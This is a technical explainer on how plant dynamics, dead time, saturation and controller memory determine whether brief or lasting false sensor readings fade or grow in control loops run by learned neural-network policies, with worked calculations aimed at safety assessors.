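# How plant dynamics damp or amplify false sensor readings in loops run by learned controllers

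## The control loop, the learned policy and the false reading

A control loop keeps a physical process near a target condition by repeatedly measuring it and acting on the measurement. Home thermostats, cruise control and chemical plant controllers all work this way. Most use a short, fixed formula to turn the measurement into an action. Researchers have also trained neural networks to do this, mostly in the last decade. Such a network is called a learned policy, and it acts on the sensor's reading whether or not the reading is correct.

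A sensor reading can be wrong for a moment because a wire has worked loose or somebody has tampered with it. The controller then takes a bad action on the physical process, which control engineers call the plant, whether it is a tank, a reactor or a vehicle. The effect may die away, or it may grow until a safety system shuts the plant down or something overheats, spills or falls over. The outcome depends on the physics of the plant as well as on the network, and an assessor can work out much of it by hand.

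### One loop, step by step

Take a tank of water with an electric heater, standing in a room at 20 °C. A thermometer, the sensor, measures the water once a minute. The policy receives the reading and outputs a heater power between 0 and 1. The heater, the actuator, delivers that power until the next reading, and the water, which is the plant, warms or cools accordingly. The temperature that the operators want, say 50 °C, is the setpoint. Suppose that full power adds 1 °C per minute, and that each minute the water loses to the room one-sixtieth of its excess over room temperature. Then:

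next temperature = temperature + power − (temperature − 20) / 60

At 50 °C the loss is half a degree a minute, so half power holds the tank where it is.

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the general case as next state = f(state, control, disturbance). The state is the set of plant quantities that affect what happens next (here a single temperature), and f is the physics. Time is divided into steps because that is how modern instruments and control computers work. The usual interval is a few seconds to minutes, according to UC Santa Barbara's lecture notes on process control.

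Leave out the disturbance for now, put the policy in place of the control, and allow the reading to be wrong:

next state = f(state, policy(state + error))

The error is the reading minus the true value, and it is zero when the sensor works. It enters the loop only through the policy, and the physics depends on the true state. For example, a thermometer that shows 40 °C does not cool water that is at 50 °C. A false reading does harm only by changing the policy's action. If the policy would have chosen the same heater power with a correct reading, the plant behaves the same way.

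Reinforcement learning researchers and control theorists both use this equation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy that acts on a perturbed observation, while the environment's next state depends on the true state. Its example is a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and may hit a wall. Control theorists used the equation earlier, and *On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2014) gives it in continuous time, with the state changing at the rate f(x, k(x + e)), where k is the controller and e is the measurement error. The equation has the same structure whatever causes the error, so the same calculation applies to a worn thermometer and a deliberately falsified reading.

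Unlike a false reading, a disturbance acts on the plant itself. If someone tips cold water into the tank and the temperature falls to 45 °C, the controller should add extra heat. If the water is still at 50 °C but the thermometer shows 45 °C, a policy that uses only the latest reading will wrongly add the same extra heat. It cannot distinguish the two cases from that reading alone. Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, call distinguishing sensor faults from real machine faults the most significant challenge in their field.

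In most real loops, unlike in the equation, sensors measure only part of the state. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulated stirred tank reactor, a vessel in which chemicals flow in, mix and react. Concentration in the reactor is hard to measure in real time, so the network has to use other measurements.

### Time constant, dead time and inertia

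If the heater in the example goes from half power to full and stays there, the water warms toward 80 °C, where the heat lost again equals the heat supplied. It covers about 63% of the 30-degree rise in the first hour, reaching 69 °C, and is near 76 °C after two hours and 78.5 °C after three. The time a plant variable takes to cover the first 63% of a change is its time constant, which is one hour here. The textbook chapter *Self-regulating, Integrating, and Runaway Process Characteristics* gives the general figures as 86.5% after two time constants, 95% after three and more than 99% after five, when engineers often treat the variable as settled.

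Dead time is the delay before the plant begins to respond. In the chapter's example, biscuits travel from an oven to a temperature sensor, so a change in oven heat does not affect the measurement until the first affected biscuit arrives. Instruments add more dead time, and battery-powered wireless transmitters may send an update only every few minutes. According to the chapter, dead time is a far worse problem for feedback than a long time constant. Corrections that take effect late can push in the wrong direction and cause an oscillation.

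Process engineers loosely use "inertia" to mean a plant's resistance to rapid change. Some plants have two stores, one feeding the other, like the air in a hot oven and a potato warming in it. When the power is cut, the air starts to cool at once, but the potato keeps warming for a while because the air is still hotter than it is. A plant like this can therefore reach its largest deviation after the sensor readings are correct again.

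The plant is in steady state when its variables have stopped changing. A transient is the period in which it moves from one steady state to another, as in start-up, shutdown or a change of setpoint. UC Santa Barbara's notes also list changes of product grade, pump failures, and a hurricane at a refinery.

### What the plant does when left alone

Suppose that the action stays fixed and nobody corrects it. What follows depends on whether the plant has some feedback of its own.

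Water in a heated tank loses heat faster as it gets hotter, so it settles at one temperature for each heater power. Textbooks call such a plant self-regulating. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Operability of Processes* (2006) models it as τ dy/dt + y = Kx, where y is the deviation of the plant variable from its usual value, x is the deviation of the input, τ is the time constant and K is the plant's gain.

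An integrating plant has no such resting point. The standard example is the liquid level in a tank with a pump controlling the outflow. If 450 gallons a minute run in and 380 run out, the tank gains 70 gallons every minute, however full it is. The MIT notes describe an engineer who matches the two flows by hand and goes home. The inflow then rises a little, and the engineer could use the tank's area and the mismatch to calculate when the level will get too high.

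An unstable plant moves away from its balance point at a growing rate. The classic example is the inverted pendulum, a stick balanced upright on a cart. The further the stick leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. Many heat-releasing chemical reactions are also unstable, since heat speeds up the reaction and the reaction makes more heat. In MIT OpenCourseWare's equation, an unstable plant has a negative time constant, and the deviation grows exponentially.

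The difference is clearest in what happens to a small deviation that remains after the action returns to its correct value. Water that is one degree too warm is only about 0.37 degrees too warm an hour later, a level that is one centimetre too high stays there, and a stick that leans by one degree falls over.

These labels can depend on the time scale and on the plant's operating state. According to the MIT notes, a self-settling tank with its outlet valve almost shut has such a long time constant that it is in practice an integrator. The heated tank also looks like an integrator if it is watched for only five minutes. In a pressurised water reactor, the cooling water supplies enough natural feedback to make nuclear fission self-settling. The graphite-moderated reactor at Chernobyl had too little of this feedback, especially at the low power at which its operators were running it on the day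 of the accident, according to *Self-regulating, Integrating, and Runaway Process Characteristics*.

### The fixed formula and the learned policy

The usual fixed-formula controller is the PI controller, short for proportional-integral. It takes the gap between setpoint and reading and computes:

action = kp × (gap now) + ki × (sum of all gaps so far)

An engineer chooses the two numbers kp and ki. PID control adds a third term for how fast the gap is changing. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. In another survey of boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4% of the controllers were plain PI. In 2025, Bloor and colleagues still described PID as dominant.

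With the proportional term alone, the heated tank would settle slightly off its setpoint, because some gap has to remain to keep the heater on. Adding the sum fixes this, because a steady gap then makes the action keep growing, so the loop can settle only where the gap is zero. But a false reading adds a false gap to the sum, and that amount stays there after the sensor recovers, until gaps of the opposite sign cancel it.

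A learned policy also maps readings to actions, but it uses thousands of trained weights instead of kp and ki. In reinforcement learning, a training program lets the network try actions, scores the results (on distance from setpoint and energy used, for example), and adjusts the weights to improve the total score over time. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce an existing expert's actions. The expert may be a person or a controller that is slower and needs more resources. *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025) trains a satellite-pointing controller this way. Reinforcement learning usually takes place in simulation, and Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, warn of the resulting "reality gap", the drop in performance when a policy moves from the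 simulator to the real system.

For someone judging the loop, the main disadvantage of a network is that the strength of its response is hard to determine. A PI controller's settings specify how strongly it responds, and this is the same at every temperature. A network may respond weakly at 48 °C and violently at 52 °C, and nobody can tell this by inspecting the weights. Bloor and colleagues also note that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee a stable loop or provide setpoint tracking without a lasting offset, both of which process engineers expect.

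Partly for this reason, much of the recent work keeps the old controller and adds a network to it. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, built a PID layer into the policy, and on a simulated stirred tank reactor it outperformed both plain reinforcement learning and a fixed PID controller. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a network to find good operating parameters and a tuned PID controller to apply them, also in simulation. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, a PI controller moves the valve until the valve's position matches the network's output. An assessor should therefore expect loops in which a false reading passes through both a network and a formula before it reaches the valve.

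### Kinds of false reading

The large engineering literature on sensor faults has no settled vocabulary. Four fault patterns are enough here, each defined by how the error in the loop equation behaves over time.

- **One wrong sample:** the error is large at a single step and zero before and after.
- **A lasting offset:** the error keeps the same value for as long as the fault lasts, for instance because of poor calibration or, in an example from Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, because a thermocouple has begun to come away from the surface whose temperature it measures.
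- **A held value:** updates stop and the controller goes on using the last one, so that the error is the last received state minus the present state, zero at first and changing as the plant moves.
- **Noise:** the error takes a new random value at every step, as in the satellite study, which gives its simulated gyroscope a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second.

A controller can receive a held value even when the sensor works. Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues explain in *CPS* (2014) that industrial controllers generally store each measurement in a memory register and read that register every cycle, whether or not a fresh value has arrived. The policy then receives the same constant input as it would from a sensor stuck at that level.

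The sources define fault terms differently, so readers should check definitions before comparing results. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses "spike" for an error at a single time step. *Tureis* (2026), which deals with smart-home sensors, calls an isolated wrong reading an "outlier" and reserves "spike" for consecutive bad readings. Jombo and colleagues use "spike" for errors that recur at regular intervals. "Drift" usually means an offset that grows slowly, but the forecasting benchmark uses it for a constant offset.

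### The question to put to a loop

Suppose the same plant is run twice from the same starting state under the same policy, once with true readings throughout and once with some readings that are false for a while before becoming true again. How large does the gap between the two runs become, and does it close after the false readings end?

An assessor needs to know both how far false readings can push the plant and whether it will recover once the readings are true again, since neither answer implies the other. Full heater power can never take the example tank beyond 80 °C, and a sensible policy will bring it back to 50 °C once true readings resume. But if a safety switch cuts in at 75 °C, the tank has already left its safe range, meaning the set of plant states without shutdown, damage or crash, even if it later returns to 50 °C. A pendulum may have tipped by only two degrees when true readings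 resume and still be beyond what the cart's motor can recover.

The type of plant does not by itself determine whether the effects of false readings fade or grow, because the controller keeps acting on the plant after the false readings end. A well-functioning policy can return a tank's liquid level to its setpoint even when the level would not return on its own. An overly aggressive policy can destabilize a stable plant, and MIT OpenCourseWare's notes describe a stable process that became unstable when the controller's gain was set too high. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the effects of a false observation may take many steps to appear, which makes them harder to evaluate than a single wrong answer from an image classifier. In a tank with a one-hour time constant and one reading a minute, that can mean several hundred steps.

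## Calculating what one brief false reading does to the plant

For a plant with one state variable and a policy that responds in proportion to its reading, a pocket calculator is enough to follow a false reading from the first wrong action until the effect disappears. The example here is a self-regulating plant with a time constant of 100 seconds, whose sensor and policy both run once a second. The heated tank's one-hour time constant would make the tables too long.

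### One loop in numbers

Let x be the deviation of the plant variable from its setpoint, and u the deviation of the action from the value that holds the plant there. The units do not matter; they could be percent of the sensor's range. From one second to the next:

x[k+1] = a·x[k] + b·u[k], with a = 0.990 and b = 0.00995

The number a is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one second if the policy does nothing. The value of b gives the plant a gain of 1, meaning that one extra unit of action eventually moves it by one unit. The policy is

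u = −K(x + error), with K = 4

where K is the policy gain. (For a neural network, K is the slope of its response near the present state.) Putting the second equation into the first gives

x[k+1] = (a − bK)·x[k] − bK·error

The number in brackets is the closed-loop factor, L, which is 0.950 here. With accurate readings, any deviation therefore shrinks by 5% a second, compared with 1% a second without the policy. The last term is the effect of the false reading. If the sensor reads 10 units too high, the policy pushes the plant down by 0.00995 × 4 × 10 = 0.40 units.

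If the error lasts for n seconds, the plant receives n such kicks, and each one shrinks by the factor L every second after it arrives. They add up to

displacement = bK · error · (1 − Lⁿ) / (1 − L)

which is 0.40 units after 1 second, 3.2 after 10 and 7.6 after 60. However long the error lasts, the displacement never passes 8.0 units, which is K/(1 + K) times the error. Once the readings are true again the kicks stop, and the displacement fades with a time constant of about 20 seconds. After a full minute of false readings, the 7.6 units fall to 2.7 in 20 seconds and to less than 0.4 in another 40.

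This displacement is exactly the difference between the run with false readings and the run with true ones. Because the loop is linear, any disturbance common to both runs cancels in the subtraction. This holds only while the policy gain stays constant and the actuator stays within its limits.

### A stronger policy and a slower plant

The table repeats the calculation with a higher policy gain, then with the original gain on a plant with ten times the time constant. The error is 10 units in every row.

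| Loop | After 1 s | After 10 s | After 60 s | Limit | Time constant of the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 4, plant time constant 100 s | 0.40 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 20 s |
| K = 9, plant time constant 100 s | 0.90 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 s |
| K = 4, plant time constant 1,000 s | 0.04 | 0.39 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 200 s |

A single wrong sample moves the plant more than twice as far with K = 9 as with K = 4, but the plant also recovers about twice as fast. From about 15 seconds after the wrong sample, the loop with the higher gain has the smaller deviation. Summed over every second until it disappears, the deviation totals 8.0 unit-seconds for K = 4 and 9.0 for K = 9. Raising the gain further barely increases this total, which cannot exceed 10, but it keeps increasing the peak deviation, which reaches 5 units at K = 50. Above K = 200, the closed-loop factor falls below −1 and the loop oscillates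 with growing amplitude even with a perfect sensor. Dead time lowers this limit considerably.

The slower plant moves only about an eighth as far in the first 10 seconds, but its limit is the same. Its accumulated deviation after one wrong sample is also the same, because the smaller initial deviation takes ten times as long to fade. Inertia therefore helps when harm depends on the peak deviation. For example, a slow plant may stay below the level of a trip switch during a false reading that would shut down a fast one. Inertia alone doesn't reduce harm that builds up with time spent off target, as when a product slowly spoils.

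A lower gain reduces the effect of a false reading, but it also makes the policy correct less for real disturbances. A steady disturbance that would push the uncontrolled plant 10 units off target leaves it 2 units off with K = 4 and 1 unit off with K = 9. A steady sensor error of 10 units leaves it 8 units off with K = 4 and 9 units off with K = 9. The two offsets add up to 10 for every value of K, so changing K to reduce one increases the other by the same amount.

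### The same closed-loop factor on three plants

Suppose that engineers tune a policy for each type of plant so that L is 0.95 every time. All three loops then recover from a deviation equally fast, and anyone who tested only their recovery would find them identical. Since bK equals a − L, the limiting displacement per unit of error is

(a − L) / (1 − L)

The next table gives the result, along with the place where each plant settles if its sensor reads 10 units too high for good.

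| Plant | a | Limit per unit of error | True deviation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulating | 0.990 | 0.8 | −8 | +2 |
| Integrating | 1.000 | 1.0 | −10 | 0 |
| Unstable | 1.020 | 1.4 | −14 | −4 |

The last two columns show the reason for the difference. The self-regulating plant drifts back toward its resting point by itself, so it settles 8 units low, where its upward drift cancels the policy's remaining downward push. An integrating plant has no such drift, so it stops only when the policy stops pushing. That happens when the reading is zero, which leaves the plant off by the full sensor error.

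Without correction, any deviation in the table's unstable plant doubles in about 35 seconds. At 10 units low, the sensor would read zero, so the policy would do nothing and the plant would keep falling. The plant can settle only where the policy pushes it back up, which requires a low reading, so the true deviation has to be larger than the sensor error. Similarly, if a balanced stick's angle sensor is off by one degree, it reads upright when the stick leans by one degree, and gravity keeps pulling the stick over.

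No choice of gain avoids this. The formula can also be written as 1 + (a − 1)/(1 − L), and a − 1 is positive for an unstable plant, so the multiplier is above 1 in every stable loop. A gentler policy makes it larger. The unstable plant multiplies a lasting error by 1.2 with L = 0.90 and by 3.0 with L = 0.99. On the self-regulating plant, a gentler policy reduces the multiplier, from 0.9 with L = 0.90 to 0.5 with L = 0.98. An assessor who learns that a policy "responds smoothly" therefore has to know whether the plant is unstable or self-regulating before counting that as a safeguard.

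The displacement also depends on how long the error lasts. A single wrong sample of 10 units moves the unstable plant by 0.7 units at L = 0.95 and by 0.3 at L = 0.99. The gentle policy (L = 0.99) displaces the plant less for nearly a minute of continuous error, and more after that. These figures assume a constant offset, with a reading that still rises and falls with the plant. A reading held at one value removes the feedback, which then no longer limits how far an integrating or unstable plant moves.

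### Slow, fast and rhythmic errors

Few sensor errors are perfectly constant. Control engineers deal with changing ones by treating an error as a sum of sine waves and working out by how much the loop multiplies each wave. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call this multiplier the complementary sensitivity function, T. It leads from the sensor error to the plant, and it equals

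T = PK / (1 + PK)

where P and K are the responses of the plant and of the controller at the frequency in question.

On the example loop with K = 4, a sensor error that swings by 10 units either way with a period of 1,000 seconds makes the plant swing by 7.9 units either way, almost as much as it would move for a constant error of 10 units. The plant swings by 5.0 units at a period of 100 seconds and by 0.66 at 10 seconds. If the error changes sign at every sample, the plant moves by only 0.20 units. The loop passes slow errors and filters out fast ones, and the change happens at a period of around two minutes. A single wrong sample contains all frequencies equally, so the plant filters out most of it. An offset or a slow drift consists almost entirely of low frequencies, which the loop passes.

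The matching multiplier for disturbances is the sensitivity function, S = 1/(1 + PK). Dahleh and colleagues point out that S + T = 1 at every frequency, which is the general form of the trade between 2 and 8 units above. Designers accept this trade because disturbances and setpoint changes are mostly slow, while measurement noise is mostly fast. They make the loop respond strongly at low frequencies and weakly at high ones. This reduces the effect of noise but doesn't protect against an offset, since T has to be close to 1 wherever the plant follows its setpoint closely. With the integral term of a PI controller, T is exactly 1 for a constant error, so the example plant ends up 10 units off instead of 8.

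Some loops also amplify errors in a band between the slow and the fast. Picture a trolley on a level track, which a policy holds in place by pushing it in proportion to its measured distance from a mark:

acceleration = −0.04 · velocity − 0.01 · (position + error)

If somebody shoves the trolley, it swings back and forth about once every 64 seconds, and friction makes the swings fade with a time constant of 50 seconds. A constant sensor error of 10 units shifts the trolley by 10 units. An error that swings by 10 units either way with a period of 10 seconds moves it by only about 0.3. If the period is 65 seconds, close to the trolley's own, resonance makes the trolley swing by 25 units either way. The full swing takes a few minutes of regular error to build up, so one wrong sample cannot cause it, but a fault that recurs at steady intervals can. Quadrupling the policy's gain raises the peak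 to about 50 units, at a period of 32 seconds.

At its resonance the trolley is also about two and a half times as sensitive to outside disturbances. S and T can both be that large and still add up to 1 because each has a phase as well as a size. Dahleh and colleagues show that at any frequency the size of T is at least the size of S minus 1, so a loop that multiplies disturbances by 3 at some frequency multiplies sensor errors there by 2 or more. They also describe the "waterbed effect", in which reducing S in one range of frequencies raises it in another, as happens in most practical loops. A test showing that a policy rejects slow disturbances well therefore doesn't show at which frequencies S has risen.

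If the plant is unstable, no controller, learned or otherwise, can shrink sensor errors at every frequency. *Limitations for SISO systems*, a set of course notes on loops with one sensor and one actuator, gives a short proof. An unstable plant can produce a growing deviation with no input, so its response P is infinite at that rate of growth, and T = PK/(1 + PK) equals 1 there whatever the controller. The maximum modulus principle, a theorem of complex analysis, then implies that the magnitude of T must reach at least 1 for some steady sine wave.

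The bound is higher for an unstable plant that also moves the wrong way at first when the action changes. In the notes' example of such a plant, the peak of T exceeds 1.67 under every possible controller. The notes also give a minimum speed for the loop, which must respond to frequencies up to about twice the plant's rate of growth to keep the peak of T down to 2. For the unstable plant in the table, this means responding to sensor errors with periods longer than about 160 seconds as if they were real changes. Dead time sets a maximum speed, so an unstable plant with dead time may have only a narrow range of workable speeds.

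For plants with more than one state, the performance lost by making a controller robust depends on how well the actuators can move each part of the plant and how well the sensors can measure it. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares a controller designed for ordinary random disturbances with one designed for worst-case disturbances as well. It gives an upper bound on how much worse the second performs when the disturbances are only random. The bound is inversely proportional to a measure of how easily the actuators can move the plant in its least responsive direction, so the loss is small when they can easily move every state.

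In that analysis, the controller knows the state exactly. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023), by the same team, adds worst-case measurement errors. In its simulations, states that are hard to move and states that are hard to measure made each other's effect worse. The paper's formulas cover control and estimation separately, so the evidence for this combined effect comes from the simulations. The result still suggests that an assessor should ask early which states the policy can neither measure well nor move easily.

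### Deviations that grow before they fade

With several states, the closed-loop factor becomes a matrix. Engineers split its behaviour into modes, which are patterns of deviation that each have their own factor. If all these factors are below 1 in size, every deviation eventually fades. With a single state and a factor between 0 and 1, the deviation shrinks at every step, but with two or more states it may grow a great deal before fading.

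The trolley shows how this happens. Suppose its sensor reads 10 units too high for one second. The false reading changes the trolley's velocity first, so at the end of that second the trolley is only 0.05 units from its mark but is rolling at 0.1 units per second. That velocity then carries it farther away, and about 13 seconds later it is 0.76 units from its mark, roughly fifteen times as far as when the sensor recovered.

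Growth of this kind does not require any swinging. Embree and Carden (2012), in *Pseudospectra and Nonnormal Dynamical Systems*, give a two-state example:

rate of change of x₁ = −0.5·x₁ + 500·x₂

rate of change of x₂ = −5·x₂

Both modes decay, one at a rate of 0.5 and the other at a rate of 5. Yet from a start of one unit in each state, x₁ grows to nearly 77 units by time 0.4 and decays only later. This happens because the two modes are almost the same pattern. The starting state consists of about 112 units of the slow mode minus 111 units of the fast one, and at first these nearly cancel. The fast mode then disappears while most of the slow mode remains, so they no longer cancel.

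The effect in this example looks so large partly because of the choice of units. If x₂ is a pressure and x₁ a temperature, measuring the pressure in a smaller unit makes the 500 smaller without changing anything in the plant. Embree and Carden therefore say that applications must use a physically relevant measure of size. A sensible choice for a safety assessment is to express each state as a fraction of its distance to the edge of the safe range. This fraction doesn't depend on the units, and growth from 0.01 to 0.77 uses up most of the margin.

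The problem of units disappears when the growth shows up in one and the same variable. *Peak Effects in Stable Linear Difference Equations* (2018) studies variables whose next value is a weighted sum of their last few values. Some starting conditions lead to a peak if and only if the sizes of the weights add up to more than 1. For example:

next value = 1.8 × latest value − 0.81 × the one before

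Both modes have a factor of 0.9, so the loop is stable, but the absolute values of the weights add up to 2.61. If the variable has been at zero and is then 1 unit off, it rises to 3.9 units within eight steps before it falls. The peak is 7.5 units with both factors at 0.95, and 111 units with three modes at 0.95. Peaks grow as the factors approach 1 and as the number of past values rises, so large peaks are particularly likely in slow plants with several stores in series.

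Whether a deviation grows before it fades depends on the starting condition. In the same example, if the last two values are 1 and then 0.9, the variable falls steadily by 10% a step and never peaks. A simulation that starts from a few arbitrary deviations can therefore miss the effect. A more reliable check is to compute successive powers of the closed-loop matrix and, for each power, find the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a deviation. If that factor ever exceeds 1, some deviations grow before they fade, and its maximum is the most that any can grow.

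Transient growth also occurs in large engineering models. Embree and Carden show a 55-state model of wing flutter on a Boeing 767, which is unstable until a controller stabilizes it. The modes of the stabilized model all decay, with no sign of what they call its exotic transient behaviour. According to Harvard's *Non-normal dynamics and transient growth*, scientists have used the same mechanism to explain why some weather systems develop explosively.

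Every formula in this section treats the plant as linear, which is a fair approximation only for small deviations, so a large peak can make the calculation invalid. Embree and Carden show this with a heat equation that has an extra nonlinear term. In the linear version, which is stable, a small disturbance grows and then dies out. In the full equation, the growth makes the nonlinear term large enough to dominate, and the disturbance does not die out. An assessor should therefore compare the predicted peak with both the edge of the safe range and the range in which the linear model still matches the plant.

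## Adding the learned policy: gain, saturation and memory

The calculations above treat the policy as a constant gain, K. A neural network's gain varies with the state, its actions have upper and lower limits, and some networks keep using old readings after newer ones arrive. The plant with a 100-second time constant and one reading per second is enough to show the effect of each feature.

### Local gain and the Lipschitz constant

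Near any given state, a smooth network behaves like a proportional controller. If the reading rises from 3.00 to 3.01 and the action falls by 0.12, the local gain is 12, which replaces K in the closed-loop factor. With several readings and several actions, each reading-action pair has its own local gain, and these gains form a matrix called the Jacobian. An assessor who has the network's weights can compute the Jacobian exactly at any state. Without the weights, the assessor can estimate it by changing each reading slightly and recording how the actions change.

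*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) measures the local gains of a learned flight controller. The versions that explored for longer during training had higher local gains. They followed their targets more accurately but were also more sensitive to input errors.

Local gain describes small errors only. For a large false reading, the change in the action is policy(state + error) − policy(state), which depends on everything the network does between the two values. The Lipschitz constant sets an upper limit on this change. It is the smallest number Lip for which

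change in action ≤ Lip × change in reading

holds between every pair of readings. For a differentiable policy, this amounts to a cap on the local gain in every state, as *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes.

The limit given by a Lipschitz constant can be very loose. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that no single constant suits every region of a network's input. Suppose a network has a gain of 4 everywhere except in a band 0.1 units wide, where the gain is 300. Its Lipschitz constant is 300, which limits the change in action from a 10-unit sensor error to 3,000, but the largest change such an error can cause is about 70.

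The constant also measures only the size of a response, not its direction. *CMR* (2026), a paper on walking robots, uses it to bound how far false readings can push a robot off course. At each step, the action error is at most the policy's largest gain times the sum of the reading error and the deviation so far, and the robot's dynamics then multiply the result. The derivation then drops the part of the action error that comes from the deviation, so its growth rate is too low. On the example plant with K = 4, keeping that part gives a factor of 0.99 + 0.04 = 1.03 per second, because the method treats the policy's correction as if it might push the wrong way. The true factor is 0.95. After a minute of readings that are 10 units too high, the bound on displacement is 64 units, while the actual displacement is 7.6.

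A small Lipschitz constant is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable loop. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) similarly argue in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* that we can infer little about the loop from guarantees for the network alone, without also analyzing the plant.

### How steep a network can be

The example loop stays stable up to a gain of about 200, so it would still settle if a network's local gain reached 150 in places.

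This assumes that every action takes effect at once. APMonitor's *First Order Plus Dead Time (FOPDT)* gives the usual model for a plant where it does not:

τ dy/dt = −y + Kp · u(t − θ)

Here θ is the dead time, τ the time constant and Kp the plant's own gain. With 5 seconds of dead time, each correction responds to the deviation of 5 seconds earlier:

x[k+1] = 0.990 · x[k] − 0.00995 · K · x[k−5]

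This loop loses stability at a gain of about 29. At that gain the plant swings with a period of about 21 seconds, and each correction arrives just late enough to keep the swing going. The table gives the gain limit for other dead times and for a plant ten times as slow.

| Dead time | Highest stable gain, time constant 100 s | Highest stable gain, time constant 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2,000 |
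| 1 s | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 s | 29 | 285 |
| 20 s | 8.3 | 77 |
| 50 s | 3.8 | 32 |

When the dead time lasts several steps but is still much shorter than the time constant, the limit is roughly 1.6 times the time constant, divided by the product of the dead time and the plant gain. A slow plant with little dead time can therefore have a very steep network in its loop. But with 50 seconds of dead time, the slow plant's limit is about the same as the fast plant's with 5 seconds. Exact limits were already known for PID controllers on first-order plants with dead time, and *Stability of PID-Controlled Linear Time-Delay Feedback Systems* (2008) extended them to plants of any order.

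The ratio varies widely between real plants. ISA's *PID Tuning Appendices* list a typical dead time of 2 minutes and a time constant of 100 minutes for vessel temperature, which gives a limit of about 80. For distillation column temperature, they list 40 and 200 minutes, which gives a limit of only about 8.5, even though the column is the slower plant. According to ISA, the total dead time of a loop also includes delays in the valve and transmitter and half the controller's execution interval, so a network that computes its action slowly lowers the limit further.

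The delay margin is the extra dead time that would make the loop unstable. It equals the phase margin divided by the crossover frequency, both of which an engineer can read off the loop's frequency response. The example loop has a delay margin of about 46 seconds with K = 4 and less than 3 seconds with K = 50. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends a margin of at least one sampling period, which would cap the example plant's gain at about 100. Davison and Tonita (2005) show that even a stable sampled loop necessarily becomes more sensitive to errors in the plant model as the sensor delay grows and as the loop becomes faster.

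The unstable plant in the previous section grows by 2% a second. A proportional policy needs a minimum gain to hold it in place, and dead time sets a maximum. The two limits are equal at 50 seconds of dead time, and with any longer dead time no proportional policy can stabilize the plant.

A network's local gain matters most where the plant spends its time. If a network had a gain of 60 close to the setpoint and 4 farther out, its loop with the example plant and 5 seconds of dead time would never settle. It would swing around the setpoint, and the lower gain farther out would limit the size of the swings. With dead time, checking the gain at each state is only a guide to stability, because a gain that changes as the plant moves can destabilize a loop that would be stable with the gain fixed at any of its values.

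### Saturation and switching

Every actuator has limits, and many networks have an output function that levels off at those limits. Suppose the action in the example loop cannot go beyond 20 units either way. A reading that is 100 units too high for a minute then displaces the plant by 9 units, instead of the 76 it would without the limit. An error of 1,000 units for the same time displaces it no further. For large errors, the actuator's range therefore predicts the displacement better than the network's gain does.

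The same limit applies to the recovery. At 9 units below the setpoint, the policy's output is 36 units of action, but the actuator delivers only 20. This delays recovery by a few seconds on a self-regulating plant, but can prevent it on an unstable one. If the actuator can move the 2%-a-second plant by at most 0.2 units a second, then at 10 units from the setpoint the plant moves away as fast as the actuator can push it back. Beyond that point, no policy can recover it, even with perfect readings.

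Some policies choose from a short list of actions, such as heater on or heater off. Their local gain is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the switching point. A sensor error of 10 units doesn't change the action if the true and false readings are on the same side of the switching point, while an error of 0.2 units can reverse it if they are on opposite sides. With 5 seconds of dead time and actions of +50 and −50, the example plant swings by more than 2 units either way even with a perfect sensor.

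Large robot models also pick from a fixed set of actions, because they generate actions as language models generate words. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) studies how the resulting rounding errors build up. In their analysis, the harm grows only polynomially with the number of steps if the dynamics are stable and the policy assigns nearly the same action probabilities to nearby states. A deterministic on/off switch does not meet the second condition at its switching point.

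### Memory

A policy without memory stops responding to a false reading as soon as a true one arrives. Many policies have memory, and the simplest kind is a stack of recent readings. If the policy averages the last ten, a single reading that is wrong by 10 units becomes an error of 1 unit that lasts ten seconds. The largest displacement falls slightly, from 0.40 to 0.36 units, but averaging also delays the policy's response to real changes, which lowers the highest stable gain from 200 to about 50.

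The running sum in a PI controller never discards old errors. If the example policy is given a sum with ki = 0.1, a sensor that reads 10 units too high for ten seconds leaves the plant 3.6 units low, compared with 3.2 without the sum. Twenty seconds after the sensor recovers, the plant is still 1.9 units low, compared with 1.2 without the sum.

The effect is much larger when the actuator is at its limit, because the sum keeps growing while the action cannot. Engineers call this windup. With the 20-unit limit and a reading that is 100 units too high for a minute, the sum's contribution to the commanded action grows to about 570 units. After the sensor recovers, the actuator stays at the wrong limit for nearly five minutes, and the plant drifts from 9 to 19 units below the setpoint. The usual remedy is to stop adding to the sum while the actuator is at its limit. An assessor should check for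 this remedy wherever a network receives such a sum as an input or sits on top of a PI controller.

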